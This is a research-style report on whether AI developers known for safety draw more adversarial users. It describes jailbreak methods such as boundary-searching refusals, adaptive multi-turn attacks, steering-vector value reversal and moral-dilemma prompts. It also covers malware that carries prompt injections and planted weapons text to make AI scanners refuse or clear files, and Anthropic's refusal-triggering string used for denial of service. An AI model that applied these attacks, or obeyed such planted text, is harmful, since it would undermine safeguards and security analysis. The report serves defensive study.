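# Whether a safety-committed AI developer becomes a more attractive target for adversarial users

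## What the question asks and how attackers choose a target

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, generally state publicly what their models will not help with and build in safeguards to enforce those limits. A small share of users try to get around the safeguards. Some want help with a fraud or a cyberattack, some enjoy the puzzle, and some hope to show that the company's claims are false. A strong reputation for safety might deter these users, because the developer's models are harder to misuse. It might also attract them, because a failure there is more newsworthy. Which effect is stronger depends on what "safety-committed" means and on what the attackers want.

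The label "safety-committed" covers at least three things. One is a public promise, which is easy to make and can change quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, ranked Anthropic first in the summer of 2026 with a C+. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

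Anthropic's published rules sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. The company aims to block the two riskiest: plainly malicious work such as ransomware, and professional attack testing that a criminal could equally use. It also blocks much of a third, lower-risk category, and intends to allow ordinary defensive work such as debugging.

A developer may also have safeguards that work. A safeguard is any measure that enforces a rule, from training to account bans. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Two developers with the same overall grade from the institute differed in whether their models' safeguards broke or held.

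There is no reason to expect a developer's safety promises, rules and safeguards to affect attackers in the same way. Critics can try to disprove a promise, attackers can learn from the rules roughly what is forbidden, and working safeguards make attacks harder.

### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

Developers train models to decline some requests. Many also run a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that checks what users send and what the model produces, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. A *refusal* is when the model declines a request, or the classifier blocks the request or the model's response.

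Both depend on statistical boundaries learned from examples. As ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* explains, no set of examples covers every possible input, so some inputs will always fall on the wrong side of a boundary. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets a forbidden request past its safeguards. Developers respond by stacking layers of safeguards. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 0.001% get through. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because wording that gets past one layer may well get past the next.

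Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and these errors are called *false positives*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately accepting more of them. The company sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also affects how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal jailbreak* unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours.

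Much of the recent evidence concerns Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic products built on the same underlying model. Both were released on 9 June 2026 and suspended for part of that month. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. When its classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, at first for defensive security work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two later versions of Fable.

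### Who the adversarial users are

An *adversarial user* is anyone who deliberately tries to make a model or its safeguards fail. Casual abusers are the least committed. They try a forbidden request out of curiosity or for some small advantage, and most have no special skill. Criminals want money. State-backed groups want intelligence or disruption, and they can be patient. Hobbyists and researchers want to find out whether a safeguard can be beaten, either for fun or to get it fixed. Others, such as rivals or political opponents, want the model to fail because that would embarrass the developer.

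Developers' own reports give the most detail about criminals and states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another, an espionage operator whom Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they provide little information about casual abusers, who are probably far more numerous. Google (2026) also reports attacks by private companies that query a model repeatedly to copy it, and these companies do not fit the list well.

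Hobbyists tend to publicize their jailbreaks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, relayed news that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions almost immediately. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that every reported jailbreak of the model had been minor. Both accounts can be true, because a hobbyist needs only one visible success for a public demonstration, and it need not be dangerous.

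These are roles, and one person can hold several. An extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 through two victims' bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws.

### A model of target choice

A simple formula captures most of what these people have in common:

expected gain = (chance of success × value of success) − effort − (chance of being caught × cost of being caught)

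An attacker goes ahead when the result is positive and, given a choice of targets, prefers the one with the highest result. The value should include only *uplift*, meaning what the model lets the attacker do beyond what other available tools allow.

Security researchers have used formulas similar to this one for years. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines the attacker's payoff as p·V − C, where V is the value at stake, C is the attacker's spending, and p is the probability of success, which rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020), on fooling biometric scanners, adds a penalty for getting caught. Its payoff is r(1 − p) − fp − c, where r is the reward, f is the penalty for failure, c is the cost of the attack, and p is now the probability of detection. Detection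 and failure are the same event at a scanner, but someone misusing an AI service can get the answer and lose the account days later, so this report's formula treats the probabilities of success and detection separately.

For attackers who want money, the average return matters more than the best case. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the gain must be averaged over all attempts, including failures, and that the costs include finding a suitable victim and turning access into cash. For this reason, many technically possible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example: a pet's name will open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested their predictions on two million attack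 signatures and found that mass attackers mostly stick to flaws that are easy to exploit and are slow to start exploiting new ones.

Herley makes an important exception for attackers who only want acknowledgement. They are done once they get in, and a few screenshots are enough proof. They don't have to sell anything or launder money.

ARI describes security as raising the difficulty, expense and risk of an attack, which correspond to the attacker's chance of success, effort and risk of being caught. A reputation for safety would instead affect the value of success, which none of these three covers.

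An example with invented numbers shows how the two can diverge. Suppose weak safeguards give an attacker a 60% chance of success for an effort of 100, with a 10% chance of being caught. Strong safeguards cut the chance of success to 10%, raise the effort to 300 and raise the chance of being caught to 30%. A fraudster gains 1,000 from success and loses 500 if caught, whatever the developer has promised. A publicity-seeker loses only 50 if caught, for the nuisance of a closed account. Success is worth 100 to the publicity-seeker if the developer has promised nothing, and 5,000 if it has staked its reputation on safety.

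| Developer (invented figures) | Fraudster's expected gain | Publicity-seeker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No promise, weak safeguards | 450 | −45 |
| Promise, weak safeguards | 450 | 2,895 |
| No promise, strong safeguards | −350 | −305 |
| Promise, strong safeguards | −350 | 185 |

The fraudster responds only to the safeguards. The publicity-seeker targets only the two developers that have made a promise. A developer with a promise and strong safeguards therefore deters the fraudster but attracts the publicity-seeker, while one with a promise and weak safeguards attracts both. The bottom-right figure is fragile, though, because it turns negative if success is worth less than 3,150 to the publicity-seeker or if the safeguards push the chance of success below about 6%.

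The formula is incomplete. Attackers rarely know their chances beforehand, and for some of them difficulty is part of the appeal, so a stronger safeguard is more valuable to them to beat. Attackers can also choose more than one target. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people it investigates may use different models at different stages of one operation.

### Four meanings of "more attractive"

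A developer could be a more attractive target by facing more attempts in total or more attempts per user. For example, a hypothetical developer with 100 million users and 10,000 attempts a month faces ten times as many attempts as one with a million users and 1,000 attempts a month, but the smaller developer faces ten times as many per user. The total matters for staffing a monitoring team, but the rate is a better measure of whether a reputation draws attackers.

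"More attractive" could also mean that the attackers are more skilled or that each success does more damage, and counting attempts measures neither. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, rating the risk each posed from 0 to 100. The only actor they describe as reaching the maximum was a group that had built software to let the model run much of an espionage campaign by itself. It used 30 distinct attack techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. Technical skill was also only a weak guide to the rest of the score, so skill and damage need separate measures.

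Damage per success also depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same output rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

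In the invented example, the developer with a promise and strong safeguards loses its fraudsters and gains a publicity-seeker. If fraudsters are the larger group, it faces fewer attempts and less damage, though its attackers may be more skilled. Whether this makes it "more attractive" depends on which of the four meanings is used.

### Why counts of abuse mislead

Several things besides reputation drive a developer's incident count, so comparing counts at safety-committed developers with counts elsewhere would not be enough to show whether a safety commitment attracts attackers.

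Popularity is one factor in how attackers choose a target. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that an attack on ordinary software with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on software with 10 million, but not nearly a thousand times less, so attackers choose the more popular program. This argument only partly applies to AI models, because a chatbot's users are usually not the victims. But a popular model has more users of every kind, including malicious ones, and a jailbreak for it has a larger audience. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That count is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety promises.

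Capability is harder to separate out. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's hacking skills make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", and it gave Fable 5, which has the same underlying skills, the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. If developers put their best protection on their most capable models, heavily protected models will attract more determined attackers even if those attackers don't care about the protection.

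Reporting distorts the figures further. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between a harm and a public database: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, report it, and get the report into the database. These biases multiply, so a developer whose incidents are twice as likely to pass each filter will appear to have sixteen times as many incidents as a developer with the same actual number. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that incident data usually tracks reporting behaviour more closely than the events themselves.

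An extreme case comes from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, of which Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million. According to a post at Stanford CIS, Amazon's reports came from automatically scanning its own training data for known abuse images, so they were not evidence that anyone had misused an Amazon model.

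Developers that look for misuse and publish the results have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists investment in detection as a source of bias in the disclosures of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year, but acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. In an earlier report, from August 2025, Anthropic said that its cases probably reflected patterns across all leading models, which is a reason not to treat a long list of published cases as a sign that attackers single out Claude.

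A fair comparison would need two models that are equally capable, popular and closely watched but have different reputations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't meet these conditions, even though they are the same model with different safeguards. The same company makes both, and only approved partners can use Mythos 5, so the people most likely to attack it cannot easily get access to it.

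## What refusals, published rules and firm values give an attacker

A safeguard that blocks a request makes an attack harder, but the attacker also learns from the block that the request was not allowed. Such knowledge lowers the effort of an attack in the formula for expected gain. A developer that refuses consistently, publishes its rules and trains firm values into its models might give attackers more of this knowledge than a careless developer would.

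### Refusals as feedback

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 phrasings of the same request, ranked from mildest to most blatant, and the model answers every phrasing up to some point and refuses every one beyond it. Trying them in order could take 1,000 requests, but starting in the middle is much quicker. If the model answers number 500, the boundary comes later in the list, and if it refuses, the boundary comes earlier. Testing the middle of the remaining phrasings each time halves the list with every request, so ten requests are enough to find the boundary, because 2^10 is 1,024. A list of a million phrasings would take only 20.

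An attacker can use a model's answers to find its boundaries only if those answers are clear and consistent, which honest users also want. Anthropic notifies users when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, so an attacker doesn't have to guess whether a weak answer was a refusal. At launch, the company planned to alter a narrow set of requests without telling the user, but according to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it made these interventions visible within 48 hours. A model that refuses nothing reveals no boundaries, but attackers don't need to find any because it already does what they ask.

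Unreliable answers force the attacker to repeat questions. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, asking each of ten questions five times and taking the majority answer finds the right boundary about 92% of the time, but this takes 50 requests instead of ten. If three answers in ten are wrong, the same reliability takes about 300 requests. Developers can't deliberately add much noise, though, because a model that errs on three requests in ten refuses 30% of the harmless ones and answers 30% of the harmful ones. An attacker who needs only one answer can repeat a harmful request until the model answers it.

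Account bans limit how many refusals an attacker can collect, but not how many other requests the attacker can make. An attacker who loses the account at the first refusal has to start at the mild end and move up one phrasing at a time, which may take all 1,000 requests. If the ban comes at the second refusal, the attacker can climb in big jumps until the first refusal, then go back and cover the last jump in single steps, which takes at most 45 requests. If it comes at the third, the attacker needs at most 19, not many more than with no limit on refusals. So bans protect the boundary well if they come early and new accounts are hard to get, and poorly otherwise.

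A developer can also look at requests together, since someone searching for a boundary sends many similar ones. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) examines a defence that groups similar queries and has a second language model read each group as a whole. The attacker in this study learns only whether the classifier flagged each query. Automated attacks with only this information have beaten classifiers that human testers could not, and, as the title indicates, grouping the queries does not stop them. But the defender in the study sees only the queries, while a developer that knows which account sent each one has more information.

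The ranked list also makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. Requests can vary in countless ways, so an attacker has no single ranking to search, and one who finds the boundary still has to get something harmful past it. Because of Fable 5's safety margin, even the most blatant phrasing the classifiers allow should be harmless.

Feedback from a model's replies seems to help attackers in practice. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on both models, using 7,826 harmful goals. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises, which wrap a request in the same way whatever the model replies, almost never worked. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the previous reply.

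Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single attempts with attacks spread over several turns of conversation on 15 models. With several turns, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Feedback may not explain the whole rise, because a longer conversation also gives the attacker more room to build a misleading context. But all three versions of Amazon's Nova were harder to break over several turns than in one.

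### What published rules add

Suppose an attacker learns from the developer's published rules that the boundary lies in a particular stretch of 100 phrasings out of 1,000. If refusals carry no penalty, this only shortens the search from ten requests to seven. But if the attacker loses the account at the first refusal, it cuts the worst case from 1,000 requests to 100. Published rules are therefore most useful against developers that watch their users closely, because there the attacker can't easily find the boundary by trial and error.

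How much published rules help an attacker also depends on what the developer includes in them. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block is quite detailed, but most criminals could already guess that it includes ransomware and spyware. They may learn more from the list of what these classifiers do not cover, which includes fraud without malware, getting round captchas and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. A fraudster might conclude that these activities are not blocked, but Anthropic adds that separate classifiers block some of them, and does not specify which.

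The list also describes intentions, and the classifiers' actual boundary differs from it, partly because of the safety margin. Anthropic warns that this boundary may move. It did in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. What an attacker learns by probing a classifier can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the written rule stays the same.

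Publishing how a safeguard works gives an attacker much more information. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tests Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that screens inputs by answering set questions about them, such as whether the input is a jailbreak attempt. TypeSafe's public guide recommends a specific list of questions and the scores at which to block, so an attacker can read them instead of guessing. TypeSafe also publishes nine known weaknesses, including that hostile text in the input can shift Jev's answers. Every attack in the study builds on that weakness. TypeSafe's disclosure gave the researchers their starting point, although they might have found the weakness anyway.

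Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures how easily an attacker can get hold of a jailbreak method, but not how much the attacker knows about the developer's rules. A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

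The safeguards of the best-protected leading models have become harder to beat even as attackers have learned more about them, which suggests that refusals and published rules do not give attackers a decisive advantage.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes expert attacks on two leading models released six months apart. On the older model, the experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the newer one, they had to invent a jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The institute eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Protection also varied by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's testers needed five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content.

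In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the price of finding a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts put together. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For the two models on which they found no universal jailbreak, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a minimum price, which assumes that one exists.

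| Target | Effort to find one universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | UK AI Security Institute |
| A leading model released six months later, biological misuse | More than 7 hours of expert time | UK AI Security Institute |
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 | Timm and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 | Timm and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000, if one exists | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

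Expert knowledge made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the experts' attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The experts had not tailored their attacks to any particular model, so their advantage came from general knowledge of how safeguards fail. An attacker can learn this from forums and research papers, regardless of what the target's developer publishes.

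These prices probably make the stronger models look harder to attack than they are. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the kind AIS found most effective against Fable 5. The tests also made no special use of Anthropic's published list, so they don't show how much the list helps attackers. They do show that a developer can publish detailed rules and still have models that are among the hardest to attack with common methods.

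### The AI alignment paradox

Firm values might help attackers in another way. Aligning a model means training it to follow the goals and values people intend it to have. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that the better developers do this, the easier they may make it for an adversary to give the model the opposite values. Their article is a perspective piece that offers an argument and illustrations but no experiment of its own.

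The argument starts from the idea that a model can't represent what is good without also representing what is bad. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned, so an adversary may be able to reverse it without changing the model's knowledge and skills. A model that represents good and bad less distinctly has no such clean distinction to reverse.

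West and Aydin give three illustrations. In one of them the adversary tampers with the model itself. Before a language model writes an answer, it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state. Take a question about Vladimir Putin, which a model could answer neutrally or with a pro-Putin slant. The two states are related by

v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + C

Here x is the prompt, v(x) is the model's internal state just before it writes a neutral answer, and v⁺(x) is its state just before it writes the slanted one. The *steering vector* C is a list of numbers the same length as v(x), and it doesn't depend on the prompt. Adding C to v(x) gives approximately v⁺(x), so an adversary who knows C can add it to the model's state on any prompt of this kind and get a slanted answer. Subtracting C gives an anti-Putin answer.

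Suppose a state has only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for slant, although a real state has thousands or millions. A neutral answer about Ukraine has the state (7, 0), and C is (0, 5). Adding them gives (7, 5), the state for a slanted answer on the same topic. This works because the model keeps topic and slant separate. In a less aligned model, neutral and slanted states are mixed together, so (7, 5) might still produce a neutral answer.

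Another of West and Aydin's examples concerns the model's inputs, so it applies to ordinary jailbreaks. They cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that if a model has any tendency to misbehave, however small, a long enough prompt can amplify it. They argue that trying to fix this by training the tendency away completely would further sharpen the model's sense of good and bad, and so make it easier to jailbreak.

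In the remaining illustration, the adversary changes the model's outputs rather than the model itself. After the model writes a normal answer, a second model, a "value editor", rewrites it with different values. To train the editor, the adversary needs many pairs of sentences that differ only in their values. The aligned model will help make these pairs, and a better-aligned model makes better ones. In West and Aydin's example, ChatGPT refuses to rewrite a sentence so that it justifies the attack on Ukraine, but readily removes the justification from a sentence that has one. The adversary then trains the editor on the same pairs in reverse, so that it learns to add the justification.

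Tampering with the model requires access to its internals, so it applies mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their leading models on their own servers, so an adversary would first have to steal the weights. Jailbreaking and output editing require only an ordinary account. Output editing has a limit that West and Aydin don't discuss. It can change the slant of an answer but can't supply one that the model refused to give, so it is suitable for propaganda but much less useful for building a weapon.

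### What the evidence says about the paradox

Several findings since 2025 fit parts of the argument. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models, and Davies estimates that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Under the institute's jailbreaks, the model also gave forbidden information about as accurately as it would have without safeguards, so the attackers had reversed its behaviour without damaging its abilities. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model on one narrow task made it misaligned much more broadly. That is roughly what one would expect if a model's good and bad behaviour varied along a single direction.

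All of this suggests that attackers with the right access can easily reverse a model's values. The paradox is the stronger claim that better alignment makes the reversal *easier*. A direct test would align several versions of one model to different degrees and measure how hard it is to reverse the values of each.

Comparisons between leading models suggest the opposite, at least for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into them. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so the better-protected models weren't simply the more capable ones. If the paradox dominated in practice, more safety work should have made models easier to jailbreak. But part of that work goes into classifiers and monitoring, which are separate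 from the model and could hide a weakness inside it. The comparisons are therefore evidence against the paradox for hosted products, but they don't settle whether it holds for the underlying models.

An open-weight model has no such outer layer, since anyone who downloads it can switch off any classifier that comes with it. If West and Aydin are right, a carefully aligned model released in this form is particularly easy to misalign. Even then, an attacker gains nothing from the paradox if a model that had few values to begin with would work just as well.

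Aydin and colleagues, who include both researchers who wrote the paradox article, have since proposed avoiding the problem by rewriting the training text so that a model learns values from the start. Developers usually train a model on a vast amount of text first and teach it values afterwards. Under the proposal, the model would learn from the experiences of a single first-person narrator instead of scattered documents. The narrator reads *Moby Dick*, talks with teachers and family, and moves from simple ideas to hard ethical questions. Aydin and colleagues expect skills and values to become so entangled that an attacker could no longer reverse the values alone, and so would have no clean C to add in the formula.

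Aydin and colleagues acknowledge serious obstacles to their method. A developer would have to choose the values before training begins, and customers may prefer a neutral model that they can adapt. Existing models, whose own values attackers can easily subvert, would have to rewrite the enormous training set. Aydin and colleagues think this is acceptable because nobody would be attacking the models during the rewriting. They also allow that the method might be only one more layer of defence.

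No experiment supports the proposal, and it is hard to reconcile with the original argument. If a model can't know good without knowing bad, then a model trained this way also knows the difference, and an attacker might still be able to isolate it. Removing dangerous material from the training data avoids that problem, because an attacker who reverses the model's values then has less knowledge of dangerous subjects to use. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work, but considers it unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful abilities without losing useful ones.

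### Appeals to a model's own values

Attackers may be able to exploit a model's values without changing them. A model trained to be helpful might respond to a story about someone in need, and a model trained to weigh right and wrong might be persuaded that refusing would do more harm. On this view, a model with a conscience is open to moral appeals that would not work on a plain filter.

F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), a monthly update from a security company, describes an attack of this sort called Morality Dilemma, which gives a model a corrupted ethical rule and asks it to reason from there. The value editor uses the model's values in a less obvious way. Removing the justification for a war from a sentence is a good thing to do, so nobody has to persuade the model to do anything wrong, and the harm comes from what the adversary does with the result.

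The existence of such attacks doesn't show that models with firmer values are easier to break. Anthropic trains its Claude models on an explicit set of written principles, which should give a persuader plenty of material. Yet in the same update from F5, Anthropic's Fable 5 entered F5's security ranking at the top, while Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. Fable 5 could still be relatively weak against moral arguments, since the ranking doesn't measure them separately, but any such weakness was too small to keep it from ranking first.

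Cisco found that multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate about 45 percentage points lower when the model's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering, was switched on. This is some evidence against the idea that models that think more are easier to talk round, since the rate should have risen if reasoning mainly gave attackers something to exploit. However, the result covers only one model, and the attacks were not specifically moral arguments.

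Separate classifiers limit what an attacker can gain by persuasion, because an argument that convinces the model still has to get past them. A classifier that is a language model may also be influenced to some extent, as Jev was, but the attacker has to mislead both systems with the same words.

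## Triggering refusals on purpose to blind security tools

Some attackers study a model's refusals in order to trigger them, though most want to get past them. Security teams now use language models to read suspicious files. If a model reliably refuses to deal with certain subjects, a criminal can mention them in malware, and the model may refuse to examine it.

### How a refusal becomes an off switch

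A typical AI scanner gives a model an instruction, such as to judge whether a file is dangerous, and then pastes in the file. The model receives both as one run of text and can't reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins. Attackers exploit this by writing text in the file for the model to read, a technique called *prompt injection*. They often put the text in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, so the malware works as before.

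Early attempts tried to make AI security tools report malware as safe. In 2025, Check Point Research found malware containing an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. The researchers' own AI analysis system still detected the malware, according to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes another early sample, whose author added a two-line comment claiming that the program only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied that comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts.

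An attacker can trigger a refusal just by including something that the safeguard is designed to block. This is simpler than getting a false all-clear, which requires misleading the model about what the code does. If the scanner rejects a file only when the model's reply contains a warning, it will let the file through after a refusal, because a refusal contains no warning.

### Malware that carries forbidden text

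Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal passwords and access keys from software developers. It spreads through the public registries where programmers download code packages, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A new wave called Hades reached PyPI in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first attack. A second attack followed on 8 June, and SecurityWeek puts the total for the wider campaign at 471 malicious files across both registries.

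The main Hades program began with a long comment containing fake system instructions. According to SC Media, the comment also told the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. The security company Socket, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), thinks the attackers wanted to disrupt scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a model. The model might then refuse, get confused or reach a verdict before it came to the malicious code.

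It isn't clear who wrote the comment. Gurucul's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that researchers link the early waves to a group called TeamPCP. But the worm's complete source code became public on 12 May 2026, so anyone could have adapted it by June.

State-backed attackers have used the same trick. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware and contains a comment with a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the group has previously broken into organisations and passed access to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. The comment is evidence that UAC-0099 expected an AI scanner, but it doesn't show that the decoy defeated one.

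Adding such a comment takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of success could justify it. Fetterman, who works at Cisco's threat research group Talos, studied 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that carried text addressed to AI tools. The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. But the text has to be readable for the model to react to it, so an ordinary keyword search can find it too.

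### One file, several models

The clearest evidence that refusal triggers can work comes from JFrog, which sells software security tools. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a test using a related Shai-Hulud sample that opened with text about classified weapons documents. JFrog gave this one file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, through the programming interface (API) that other software uses, inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

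| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, every mode tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, API | Blocked |
| Gemini, chatbot | Completed the analysis |
| ChatGPT | Completed the analysis |
| DeepSeek | Completed the analysis |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Completed the analysis |

The models that finished reported both the hidden malicious code and the planted text. No model declared the file safe. In the blocked cases, Cohen could see on the screen that the model had begun to point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before a separate safeguard replaced the answer with a refusal, so the user never received the finding.

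Although Claude was the only model that JFrog found blocked everywhere, a developer can evidently make safety commitments without its models failing this test. OpenAI also publishes rules and trains its models to refuse, but ChatGPT completed the analysis. Gemini's two results came from a developer with the same public promises in both cases, and differed only in how the safeguards were set up.

The test covered only one sample, using each service's settings in mid-June 2026. Cohen expects the results to change as developers adjust their safeguards. The test also can't measure how often real scanners miss malware this way, because that depends on how they handle a refusal.

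### Anthropic's test string

For a time, Claude could be stopped more dependably with a fixed string of characters that always triggered a refusal, which Anthropic itself had created and documented. When a classifier stops Claude partway through an answer, the software that called the model receives a fragment of text and a code meaning "refusal", with no explanation. Programmers need to check that their products can handle this, and the string let them do so without writing a forbidden request.

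The string worked wherever Claude read it, including in text written by strangers. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how an attacker could plant it in a support ticket, a wiki page or a shared chat. If the application stored the conversation and resent it to Claude with each new message, Claude would keep refusing until someone removed the string. A user could also put the string in their own messages to stop a Claude-based moderator from checking them. Because the string worked only on Claude, an attacker could infer from a refusal that a product was using Claude. Frichette lists a case of malware that used the string.

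People other than criminals also used the string. The blogger Aphyr, tired of machine-written spam, put it on every page of a personal website so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read a page. A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude from working on a code repository, and Aphyr thought it would. When another reader complained that publicity would ruin the trick, Aphyr replied that the string was already in Anthropic's documentation.

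According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026. The string had no meaning of its own, so Anthropic could change how Claude reacted to it without weakening any protection. Text about nuclear weapons is harder to deal with because the classifier is supposed to block real requests for help with such weapons. The developer has to teach the classifier to recognise when the same words are part of a file that someone wants examined.

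### Experiments on misleading and blocking models

In March 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found scripts on its network containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers. To measure how well such notices work, Cloudflare (2026) scattered between one and 1,000 comments through each of 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven models to judge the scripts, making 18,400 calls in total. The comments claimed that the code was innocent, so the experiment mainly tested whether models would wrongly clear the scripts rather than whether they would refuse to review them.

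The models detected 67.3% of the scripts with no added comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to about 98–99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can make a model more likely to classify a script as clean, but that a large number expose the attacker.

The figures by file size suggest a different explanation for much of this pattern:

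| File size | Scripts | Detected with no added comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Twenty comments are a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group with less than 1% comments contains many large files, which the models usually missed even without comments. Averaged over the seven models, detection was about 68% with no comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments, but for most models the comments had little effect or raised detection. Hiding malicious code in a very large file was far more effective than any message to the model.

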